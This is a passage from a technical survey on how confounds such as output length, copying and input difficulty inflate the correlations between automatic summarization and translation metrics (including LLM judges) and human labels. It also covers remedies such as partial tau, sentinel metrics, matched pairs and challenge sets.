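The correlation with density over single summaries fell to 0.28, compared with 0.59 for FactCC. Both versions were tested on the same systems and labels, so neither noise nor the narrow range of quality can explain the difference between them. In a group of nine systems, though, the gain would amount to about 11 pairs, and a tau of 0.18 is still not good. Durmus and colleagues also don't report how closely each metric follows density within the group, which the second condition of their definition requires.

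### Later checks on other metrics

Sometimes the way a metric works explains its correlation with a confound. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, proposed a metric that finds the important word sequences in a document and adds up the weights of those that appear in the summary. Longer summaries have more chances to include these sequences. On SummEval, they found that the metric's Pearson correlation was 0.24 with human ratings of relevance and 0.32 with summary length. On scientific papers the correlations were 0.42 and 0.40, and on government reports they were 0.15 and 0.02.

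The metric penalizes length, but by its formula a summary one tenth as long as the document keeps more than 99.9% of its score. The penalty becomes large only for summaries approaching half the document's length. At system level, length had a tau of 0.16 with the SummEval experts' ratings of relevance, so on this dataset the metric seems to reward something the experts cared little about.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) extended the subset test by training a small neural network to predict human labels of factual accuracy from surface features such as word overlap. They classed summaries as easy if the network was confidently right about them and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries. Two older metrics, QuestEval and SummaC, already dropped sharply on summaries of medium difficulty, while a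 prompted GPT-4o-mini and some specialised models held up better.

Part of the drop may come from mislabelled summaries. If raters marked an accurate summary as inaccurate, the network will be confidently "wrong" about it, and so will any good metric. Ramprasad and Wallace ran a second test that doesn't have this problem, comparing how much each metric's score changed when someone corrected a factual error with how much it changed after a rewording that kept the facts. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from rewordings.

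Length can also produce an apparent signal where no human labels are involved. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) examined eight measures computed from a language model's internal activations, which other researchers had hoped would indicate text quality. Two of them, Schatten norm and MOM, had Spearman correlations above 0.7 with the length of generated text and lost most of their ability to distinguish text generators once the effect of length was removed.

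### AI judges and answer length

Language models that grade other systems' outputs, often called AI judges, are reputed to prefer long answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge reached a decision. This gives a tau of 0.48 between judge and length over those pairs, although the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. The correlation alone is weak evidence of bias, since a slightly longer summary may well contain more of what matters.

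Two studies report all three correlations, with different results. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models grade 300 answers written by an instruction-tuned GPT-2, and collected nine human ratings for each answer. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models of very different sizes score 1,000 essays by American school students. The table gives Pearson correlations for the GPT-2 answers and Spearman correlations for the essays.

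| Study | Judge | Judge–human | Length–human | Judge–length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.275 | 0.159 | 0.091 |
| Tiwari | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.340 | 0.159 | −0.108 |
| Rangel and Davalos | Median of 18 models | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

For the GPT-2 answers, length hardly matters, since adjusting for it changes the judges' correlations with humans only to 0.265 and 0.364. Noise in the ratings probably doesn't explain the low agreement either, because the average correlation between pairs of the nine raters was 0.967. The judges were poor, but they were also small by current standards, and half of the answers were no longer than 77 characters, so the result is weak evidence about long answers or strong judges.

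Essay length agreed with the human scores better than the typical model did. When Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into grades, length alone reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.688, compared with 0.604 for the best model. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors most. But the models weren't counting words. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 with length, and the formula from the noise argument predicts between 0.39 and 0.52 for models that follow only essay quality, if the human scores have a reliability between 0.75 and 1.

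Combining length with the average score of the three best models raised agreement to 0.758, about the same as between two human raters (0.745), so the models' scores also contained information that word count didn't. A metric can therefore agree with human raters less than word count does and still measure something other than length. Whether length is a confound here depends on whether longer essays are really better or the raters were swayed by their length.

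The gap between how strongly human scores and model scores correlate with length also depends on the essay question. Rangel and Davalos found that the correlation between length and human scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across seven questions, while the correlation for the models' scores varied little. The gap therefore ranged from 0.08 to 0.40, and the models agreed best with humans on the questions where human scores correlated least with length. A model can look about as sensitive to length as the human raters on one question and far less sensitive on another, even if its own behaviour hardly changes.

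*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, simulated judges with a built-in preference for long responses. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judges'. The usual checks of agreement and consistency didn't reveal the preference. It appeared when the tutorial subtracted the human score from the judge's and related the difference to length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (9.5 words). This method has an advantage over comparing 0.38 with 0.56 because random rater errors weaken correlations but don't, on average, make the difference rise or fall with length. It requires both scores to be on the same scale.

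Newer judges may be less prone to the problem, but the evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. That is about a tenth of what studies from 2023 found, but the paper cautions that the result comes from a single set of instructions and one way of measuring length effects.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness by testing five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer was an expanded version with no real gain in quality. In the second, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. Three judges preferred the expanded answers, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). These four judges also chose the complete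 answer over the truncated one in at least 88% of cases, so a judge can prefer longer answers and still recognise quality.

Judges that grade answers about images show a close parallel to the 2022 result on abstractive systems. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied their tendency to prefer the more informative answer even if the image contradicts it. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. After the researchers removed pairs until that share was 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Both figures would fit a judge that is right on about nine in ten pairs where the more informative answer is correct, and on about one in ten where it isn't.

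## Can the human labels themselves follow a confound?

Word count agreed with the human scores for school essays better than most of the language models did, so a metric that rewarded only length would have looked good on that test. To find out how closely human labels follow a property like length, a researcher needs to compute tau directly between the labels and that property.

To check human labels for a confound, the test computes tau between the labels and the suspected property, which replaces the metric's score. All outputs for one input share that input's properties, such as source length, so the per-input tau is undefined for these properties and only the pooled and per-system versions can show a link. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) uses the per-system version. It ranks 6,028 source segments by length or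 another feature, ranks them again by the quality of one system's translations, and computes τ-b between the two rankings. Its quality scores come from COMET and from TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into a reference, so the taus describe those metrics. Checking human labels takes the same steps, with the labels in place of the COMET or TER scores.

A high tau between the human labels and a property can mean that the property sways the raters, that the labelling procedure introduces the correlation, or that the property is part of quality. We can't tell these explanations apart from tau alone.

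Researchers can test whether a property sways raters by showing them outputs that differ in little else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Penalizing Length* while preparing a test for metrics. A language model rephrased translations of passages of 200 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a metric picked two versions of similar quality for each passage. Two professional annotators compared the versions without being told which was shorter. Both judged the versions equal in 1,759 of 1,851 pairs, so length can have affected at most 5% of the pairs. But in most pairs the versions differed by no more than about 20 tokens, and the metric had already removed pairs with a clear difference in quality.

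The labelling procedure for WMT 2024 accidentally introduced a confound. Part of the test set was speech, and Freitag and colleagues explain that raters for English–German and English–Spanish compared the translations with an automatic transcript. The human translators had worked from error-free input, so wherever the transcript was wrong, a correct translation looked like a mistake. The human translation into Spanish lost 0.12 to 0.20 points per segment on the other kinds of text and 2.42 on speech, where it ranked second to last of 15. For Japanese–Chinese, whose raters had a corrected transcript, the human translation ranked second on speech. One of the two German human translations ranked sixth of 19 overall but would have ranked second without speech. The raters had followed their instructions, but a metric that preferred the correct translations would have had a lower tau as a result.

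### Error totals grow with the text

An MQM label is the sum of a segment's error penalties, so a longer text usually gets a worse label even if its errors are no more frequent. If system A makes one minor error every 20 words and system B makes one every 10 words, a 60-word translation by A has three errors and gets a worse label than a 20-word translation by B, which has two.

| Text | Words | Error points, A | Error points, B |
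|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Long | 100 | 5 | 10 |

A is better on both texts, but its translation of the long text has more error points than B's translation of the short one. Over the four outputs, τ-b between length and error points is 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82. Length does not affect the per-input tau between a metric and these labels, because both translations of a text have the same source length. The correlation between length and error points also appears in WMT's data. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of error points per unit of length hardly depends on segment length in the human annotations, so the total grows roughly in proportion to length.

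Whether this is a fault depends on what the label is for. The total is a reasonable measure of how much work a human editor would have to do, but as a measure of translation quality it also depends on length.

Metrics trained on such labels can learn the link. Zhang and colleagues took professionally edited translations from English into ten languages, treated them as free of errors, and joined the first segments of each document into passages of one to five segments. All six reference-free metrics they tested scored the five-segment passages lower than the one-segment passages in every language. On a 100-point scale, where one minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi and up to 13.5 for a small language model prompted to mark errors.

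Some of this drop may accurately predict the scores raters would give. By MQM standards, professional translations are seldom free of errors. Even without speech, WMT's raters took 0.8 to 2.0 points per segment off the two human translations into German in 2024. At only 0.5 points per segment, a five-segment passage would lose 2 points more than a single segment, or 8 points on the 100-point scale. But the edited translations should have fewer errors than that, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the largest drops are too big to reflect real errors. They also found that the training data for MetricX-24 contained few long examples without errors. When they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, the scores fell less on passages of more than three segments.

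Their 1,759 pairs of equally good paraphrases instead test whether a metric gives the shorter or longer translation of the same passage a higher score. The table gives each metric's result as a tau between its scores and length. A positive value means that the metric tends to score the longer version higher.

| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| xCOMET-XL | −0.05 | −0.07 |
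| CometKiwi | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With about 880 pairs per column, values between −0.07 and 0.07 could be due to chance. Outside that range, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi each favour shorter translations in one direction, and Gemini favours longer ones. A metric can therefore score long passages too low and still favour the longer translation of a given passage, so a single correlation with length would mix the two effects.

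### Metrics denied the information they need

Checking properties one at a time can miss a confound that nobody has thought of. Perrella and colleagues proposed a more general check using sentinel metrics, which are models trained to predict human scores from less information than the task requires. If a sentinel metric still agrees well with the human labels, metrics can do well on the test partly for reasons other than how well they judge translations.

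Perrella and colleagues trained three sentinels on the human MQM labels and 0-to-100 ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2022. One gets only the source text, one only the reference translation, and one only the translation to be scored. The first two have no information about the translation being scored. The third can detect clumsy wording but cannot check whether the meaning is right.

WMT included all three in its 2024 evaluation. The table gives values from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* for individual English–German translations, with ranks among 26 metrics in brackets.

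| Metric | Pooled Pearson | Per-input Pearson | Tie-aware accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0 (25) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.246 (15) | 0 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0 (25) |
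| BERTScore | 0.201 (18) | 0.229 (18) | 0.435 (18) | 0.241 (15) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |

Under pooled Pearson, the source-only sentinel beats BLEU and BERTScore, which both compare the translation with a reference. Its correlation of 0.262 means that its predictions from the source text alone account for about 7% of the variance in the human labels. The true share that depends on the source is probably larger, since the sentinel's predictions are imperfect. The labels can still be right, because hard texts do lead to worse translations. The problem is that pooling segments rewards a metric for predicting difficulty. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a segment the same score, and its advantage disappears in the other three columns.

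A source-only sentinel partly detects text length. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, such a sentinel's scores correlated with source length at −0.66, compared with −0.22 for human scores averaged over systems and target languages. The texts the sentinel rated as hard had slightly fewer errors per word than the others, while the texts with low human scores had slightly more. One likely reason is that the sentinel was trained partly on MQM totals, which grow with length. But it also learned more than length, since selecting texts by length was barely better than random selection at finding hard ones, while selecting by the sentinel's scores came close to selecting by the human scores.

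The translation-only sentinel is more worrying, because it also does well within each input. Its tie-aware accuracy of 0.517 puts it sixth, ahead of COMET-22, which uses the source, the reference and the translation. A metric that gives every output the same score gets 0.429 and the best metric gets 0.542, so the sentinel is almost four-fifths of the way from the first to the second. Under PDP it drops to 16th, with half the score of the best metric.

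DiIanni and Deutsch suspect that this sentinel mainly detects fluency and style errors, which are common but carry small penalties. That would explain the gap in rank, since such errors count for less under PDP than under tie-aware accuracy. The two statistics also diverged on this sentinel for Chinese–English. But nobody measured which errors the sentinel finds. Using its low rank as evidence for PDP also assumes that the sentinel deserves a low rank. It deserves some credit because MQM labels include fluency errors, but it's unclear how much. Even under PDP, it still ranks above BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1.

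The choice of test set matters too. These are the soft pairwise accuracies for ranking whole systems at WMT 2024, from Freitag and colleagues.

| Metric | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.610 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 |

For English–Spanish, a sentinel metric with no access to the source ranked the systems about as well as XCOMET did, but for Japanese–Chinese it did much worse than BLEU. The systems with the most fluent Spanish were probably also the most accurate, so the English–Spanish test couldn't separate metrics that check meaning from one that can't. In WMT's overall ranking, which averages six comparisons, the sentinel came 12th of 26, three places ahead of CometKiwi, which uses the source. The sentinel's score is a better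 baseline than zero, and if a metric can't beat it, the test provides no evidence that the metric checks meaning.

### When one quality stands in for another

The confound can also be another human score, since ratings of different qualities are often correlated. Raters in SummEval scored four qualities separately: relevance (whether the summary contains the important content), consistency (whether it is faithful to the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences), and coherence (how well the sentences fit together).

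Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, found a tau of 0.69 between the coherence and relevance scores of SummEval's 17 sets of outputs, and 0.53 over all 1,700 summaries. They attribute the correlation to developers improving all the qualities of a system together. It could also arise because raters let their overall impression influence every score.

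Ernst and colleagues tested whether the metrics with the highest taus measure the quality in question by damaging one system's summaries at a time. Shuffling the sentences should lower coherence, replacing verbs with their dictionary form should lower fluency, and swapping people's names should lower consistency. They then checked whether the best metric for that quality ranked the damaged system below others that had originally scored significantly lower. This never happened for coherence or fluency, and for consistency it happened to two of the 17 systems. The coherence result is unsurprising because the best metric was chrF, which counts character sequences that hardly change when sentences swap places. When people rated damaged summaries from nine systems, all nine fell in the ranking.

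Their procedure for detecting a confounding quality works as follows:

1. Choose the suspected quality, such as relevance.
2. Sort all 1,700 summaries into five groups with roughly equal human scores for it.
3. Within each group, compute the correlation between the metric and the human scores for another quality, such as coherence.
4. Average the five correlations, weighting each by the size of its group.
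5. Divide the absolute change from the original correlation by the original correlation.

A value near 0 means the suspected quality hardly matters, and a value near 1 usually means the correlation disappears. The table shows the median for the metrics designed to measure relevance.

| Agreement with | Coherence held steady | Consistency held steady | Fluency held steady | Relevance held steady |
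|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | – | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Fluency | 0.50 | 0.62 | – | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |

Holding relevance steady removes most of the agreement with the other qualities, while agreement with relevance remains in every test, so Ernst and colleagues conclude that relevance is the confound. For metrics that count repeated phrases, the same procedure pointed to coherence as the confound. For metrics that count word sequences not found in the article, it pointed to both consistency and fluency, and they suspect that an unmeasured quality underlies both: how far a summary uses its own words.

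They set no threshold for a suspicious drop, but a rough one can be estimated. Some drop is normal even for a valid metric, because summaries of similar relevance also differ less in coherence. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.53 between coherence and relevance corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.74. A noisy metric that followed only coherence would lose at most about a third of its correlation when relevance is held steady, so a drop of 0.82 is far too large for such a metric. The evidence on fluency is less clear, because holding consistency steady removes almost as much agreement as holding relevance steady.

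The procedure uses single summaries because 17 systems are too few to divide into groups. Ernst and colleagues assume that a confound found this way must also be present between systems. Their published taus can be used to check this by splitting the 136 pairs of systems in the same way as for length, but with relevance in place of word count.

| Best metric for | Tau with that quality | Tau with relevance | Pairs where that quality and relevance disagree | Metric follows that quality |
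|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: chrF | 0.40 | 0.59 | 21 | 4 |
| Fluency: METEOR | 0.61 | 0.43 | 26 | 19 |
| Consistency: ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 40 | 32 |

The suspicion holds for coherence, because chrF agrees with relevance on 17 of the 21 pairs where the two human scores conflict. But relevance can't be the source of ROUGE-3's agreement with the consistency scores. ROUGE-3, which counts three-word sequences shared with a reference summary, agrees with consistency on 32 of the 40 pairs where consistency and relevance conflict. Copying is a more likely source, since it also correlated closely with the consistency scores. METEOR, another word-matching metric, agrees with fluency on most of the pairs where fluency and relevance conflict, yet it failed the test with damaged verbs, so some confound other than relevance probably contributes to its agreement too.

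### Correcting summary metrics for length

In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) studied how 14 summary metrics respond to length, using summaries from three models on three datasets. Among summaries whose articles and reference summaries were of similar length, longer summaries scored higher on most metrics. Longer summaries might simply be better, so Guo and Vosoughi also shuffled the summaries, scoring each against the reference for a different article, where a longer summary is no better than a shorter one. The table shows how much the score rises, on a 0-to-100 scale, when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length on the news dataset.

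| Metric | Real summaries | Shuffled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| BLANC | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 |

About 70% of chrF's gain remains after shuffling, so most of it comes from length itself. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in missing words of the article. It loses nearly all of its gain after shuffling, which suggests that the gain came from longer summaries covering more. BERTScore gives longer shuffled summaries lower scores.

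Guo and Vosoughi then correct for length with a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. It predicts a metric's score from the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary and from the summarisation model. They predict each score twice, once with the summary's real length and once with the reference's length, and remove a fraction α of the relative difference from the real score. If the summary's extra length raises the predicted score by 10% and α is 1/4, the metric's score falls by 2.5%.

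Guo and Vosoughi evaluated this on SummEval's coherence scores, using system-level tau over 14 systems. At the best setting, α = 1/4, tau rose by 0.1 on average and fell for only one of the 14 metrics. A rise of 0.1 amounts to four or five more correctly ordered pairs of systems out of 91. They also chose α on the same systems they used to measure the gain, so the improvement on new systems would probably be smaller.

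They treat coherence as a measure of overall quality, but chrF agrees with the coherence scores mostly because both are correlated with relevance. A higher tau with those scores therefore doesn't show that a corrected metric measures coherence better. The same correction might lower tau with the consistency scores, which tend to rise with summary length. If raters gave longer summaries higher consistency scores than they deserved, a metric that stopped rewarding length would become more accurate, but its tau would fall.

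## How can a confound be separated from real agreement?

Guo and Vosoughi dealt with length by changing the metrics' scores. A researcher can also leave a metric unchanged and estimate what its tau would be if length, or some other suspected property, had no effect. The easiest way is to adjust the tau with a formula. Comparing only outputs of similar length is more reliable, and editing the outputs gives the clearest evidence.

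### Partial tau

Partial tau combines the three taus from the usual check for a confound, with M for the metric, H for the humans and S for the suspected property:

partial τ = (τ_MH − τ_MS × τ_SH) / √((1 − τ_MS²)(1 − τ_SH²)).

If there are no ties, the formula for partial tau is Pearson's correlation between two columns of marks, one for the metric and one for the humans. With length as the property, the metric's column has +1 for each pair of outputs that the metric orders as length does and −1 for each pair that it doesn't. The humans' column is filled in the same way. The metric's marks average τ_MS, the humans' marks average τ_SH, and the products of the two marks average τ_MH. If the metric orders every pair as length does, as it did for the five summaries of 60 to 120 words, its marks are all the same and partial tau is undefined.

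A reference page by NIST describes partial tau as the tau between two variables "after removing the effect" of others. That description is too generous. Suppose that metric scores and human labels each have a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with length and nothing else in common. If all three are normally distributed, the correlation between metric and humans is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and all of it comes from length. Converting to tau with the arcsine formula gives 0.59 for each link with length and 0.44 between metric and humans. The partial tau is then

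(0.44 − 0.59²) / (1 − 0.59²) = 0.14,

although the right answer is zero. The leftover grows with the strength of the confound. It is 0.02 if both correlations with length are 0.3, 0.06 if they are 0.5, and 0.19 if they are 0.9.

This happens because the marks record which of two summaries is longer but not by how much. When one summary is three times as long as the other, the metric and the humans will almost certainly both rate the longer one higher. When the lengths are nearly equal, both choices are close to random. The metric and the humans therefore tend to rate the longer summary higher on the same pairs, and partial tau counts this as agreement.

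Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, showed that partial tau need not approach zero as the sample grows, even when two variables are related only through a third, and urged caution in interpreting it. Partial Pearson and Spearman correlations have the same problem, although the Pearson version does give exactly zero in the normal example.

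Testing partial tau for significance makes the problem worse. Akritas and Siebert (1995), in *A test for partial correlation with censored astronomical data*, developed a test of whether partial tau is zero. In simulations, its false positive rate was 7.1% with 30 observations and 4.9% with 80, against a target of 5%. But the three simulated variables were independent, so the true partial tau was zero. In the example above, it is 0.14. With 1,000 outputs, the sampling error would be only about 0.02, so the test would nearly always be significant even though there is no real agreement.

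Akritas and Siebert applied partial tau to a sample of radio galaxies. Distance was the suspected confound, because a survey only detects a faraway galaxy if it is very bright. X-ray brightness had a tau of 0.26 with total radio brightness (68 galaxies) and 0.31 with the radio brightness of the galaxy's core (59 galaxies). Adjusting for distance lowered the first tau to 0.12 but the second only to 0.25. A difference this large between two candidates is informative, even though part of each remaining tau may be the kind of leftover that Korn described.

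A better formula exists for data that are roughly normal, or would be after some order-preserving change of scale. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) uses the fact that such a change doesn't affect tau, so r = sin(πτ/2) recovers the underlying Pearson correlation. One can convert all three taus this way and then apply the same partial formula, which gives zero for the normal example. The conversion also provides a quick check on a suspicious metric. In the earlier table, one metric had a tau of 0.6 with humans and 0.9 with the property, and the property had a tau of 0.6 with humans. Converting the metric's 0.9 and the property's 0.6, multiplying them and converting back shows that a metric that agreed with humans only through the property would reach a tau of 0.59 with them, so this metric's 0.6 is hardly better. Like the arcsine formula, the conversion is unreliable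 when there are many tied labels or clusters of systems.

No formula helps much if the confound is badly measured. Word count can be measured exactly, but copying can't, and neither coverage nor density captures all of it. If the metric and the humans each correlate at 0.8 with true copying and share nothing else, adjusting for an imperfect measure of copying will generally leave some correlation between them, which could be mistaken for real agreement.

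| Correlation of the measure with true copying | Partial Pearson | Partial tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.64 | 0.44 |

With a measure that correlates at 0.7 with the real thing, which many researchers would call good, most of the spurious agreement survives.

### Controlling for system and dataset

The confound can also be a category, such as which system wrote the output. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni et al., 2021) describes this problem in FRANK, a collection of 2,250 machine-written news summaries in which three annotators checked every sentence for factual errors. The summaries came from five systems on one news dataset, CNN/DM, and four on another, XSum. At least one error appeared in 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. A metric that only recognised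 the style of XSum would correlate with the human scores.

Pagnoni and colleagues controlled for differences between systems and datasets with a partial correlation, though they used Pearson and Spearman instead of tau. They took each summary's metric score and subtracted the average for summaries from the same system and dataset. They did the same with the human scores and correlated what remained.

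| Metric | Partial Pearson | Partial Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | 0.01 |

FEQA generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. Over all the data, its scores rose clearly with the human scores, but the fitted lines within each group were almost flat, so FEQA only distinguished the groups from each other.

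Subtracting group averages is risky with rank correlations because it can break ties. Suppose raters gave accurate summaries 1 and inaccurate ones 0, and one of system A's ten summaries was accurate, compared with three of system B's ten. After subtraction, A's nine inaccurate summaries score −0.1 and B's seven score −0.3. The raters gave all sixteen the same score, but 63 pairs of them now have an order that comes entirely from the group averages. This may explain an odd result on XSum, where nearly every summary has an error. A simple baseline that matches facts extracted from the summary and the article had a partial Pearson correlation of 0.00 there, but a partial Spearman correlation of −0.45. For tau, it is safer to compute a value within each group and average the results.

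Controlling for the system also removes some real agreement. On CNN/DM, about three quarters of the summaries from the oldest system had errors, compared with about a quarter of those from BART, a pretrained model. A good metric should detect this difference, but doing so does not raise its adjusted correlation. FRANK's figures, like the per-system tau, are therefore suited to someone who wants to find the errors in one system's summaries, but are little help in judging whether a metric can choose between systems.

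### Comparing outputs that match on the confound

Computing tau within groups also controls for length if we count only pairs of summaries with nearly equal lengths. In the table, four summaries have about 100 words and four have about 50.

| Summary | Words | Human label | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 99 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 102 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
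| 5 | 51 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 49 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 52 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Metrics X and Y both order 22 of the 28 pairs of summaries as the humans do, so each has a tau of 0.57. Twelve of the 28 pairs compare summaries of similar length, and tau computed on these pairs alone is the matched tau. X gets six of the twelve right, for a matched tau of 0, while Y gets all twelve right, for a matched tau of 1. X got its overall tau of 0.57 by scoring long summaries above short ones.

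With real data, lengths vary continuously, so someone has to decide how close two lengths must be to count as matched. The normal example, in which the metric and the humans have only length in common, shows how this choice affects the result.

| Largest gap in length allowed | Pairs kept | Tau that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.44 |
| 1 standard deviation | 52% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 28% | 0.04 |
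| 0.1 standard deviations | 6% | 0.00 |

Matching pairs loosely on the confound does no better than partial tau, and matching them strictly discards nearly all of them. Enough pairs often remain when comparing single outputs, because a test set has thousands of outputs, but usually not when comparing whole systems. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, and a strict match that keeps 6% of them leaves about five.

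Matching summaries by length can also lower tau for a metric that ignores length, because summaries of the same length are often closer in quality. Scoring a second set of human labels on the same matched pairs shows how much of the drop to expect. Without those labels, a fall from 0.44 to 0.35 is very weak evidence that the metric relies on length, though a fall to 0 is still strong evidence.

*Nonparametric testing of conditional independence by means of the partial copula* (Bergsma, 2011) traces a version of tau based on nearby pairs to 1959 and proposes a method that keeps all the data. The method replaces each metric score with its rank among outputs of similar length, expressed as a share from 0 to 1. It does the same with the human labels, then computes an ordinary tau between the two sets of shares. An output's share no longer depends on its length, so in the normal example this tau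 would be zero. In Bergsma's simulations with 20 and 100 observations, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended level unless the third variable determined the other two almost completely.

Averaging tau over summary lengths can hide differences between them. If a metric has a tau of 0.5 among short summaries and −0.5 among long ones, the average is 0, although the metric is useful for short summaries and harmful for long ones. Gijbels and Matterne (2021), in *Study of partial and average conditional Kendall's tau*, discuss such averages as measures of the strength of a relationship when a third variable is fixed. It seems wise to report the tau for each length group beside the average.

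### Changing the outputs

Formulas and matching can control only for properties that someone has thought of and measured. They also don't show whether the metric reacts to length itself or to something that varies with it. A researcher can test this by editing the outputs to change one property and checking whether the score changes.

The largest collection of such edits for translation is ACES. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) introduced it for WMT, and *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) extended it. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, each with a source text, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric should score the good translation higher. Its tau is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of translation pairs it gets right and D is the number of the rest, including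 ties. A metric that gives every output the same score therefore gets −1, which is harsher than any variant of tau that WMT used except τ₁₀.

Two of the 68 kinds of error, omission and addition, directly involve length. To make them, Amrhein and colleagues dropped a phrase from a source sentence, such as the destination of a river cruise, and had a translation model translate both versions. The shorter translation is an omission error when paired with the full source, and the longer one is an addition error when paired with the shortened source and a reference shortened to match. A metric that always scores the longer text higher would get a tau of 1 on omissions and −1 on additions. Converting the 2022 taus into the share of pairs ranked correctly separates a bias toward longer text from sensitivity to content.

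| Metric | Tau, omissions | Tau, additions | Prefers the longer text when it is right | Prefers the longer text when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.88 | 88% | 6% |
| COMET-22 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 90% | 33% |
| CometKiwi | 0.83 | 0.36 | 92% | 32% |
| MetricX-XL (trained on MQM labels) | 0.67 | −0.28 | 84% | 64% |
| COMET-QE | 0.40 | −0.54 | 70% | 77% |

The last column includes ties. COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference, chose the longer translation slightly more often when that translation was wrong than when it was right. On these pairs, it responded to length and apparently to nothing else. It would have scored a respectable 0.40 on a test with omissions alone.

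The same approach works for word overlap with the reference. One ACES example says that Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna influenced an album, and the incorrect translation replaces Madonna with "Garza" at all three levels. At the first level, the two translations differ only in the name, so their overlap with the reference is almost the same. At the second, the incorrect translation copies the reference except for the name, while the good one is a light paraphrase. At the third, the good translation uses very different wording. Moghe and colleagues found that the average tau fell much more steeply over the three levels for neural metrics with access to the reference than for metrics without it. BLEU did worst on a similar test, in which the incorrect translation was the reference with one noun made too specific. Its tau was −0.84, which means it failed on 92% of the pairs.

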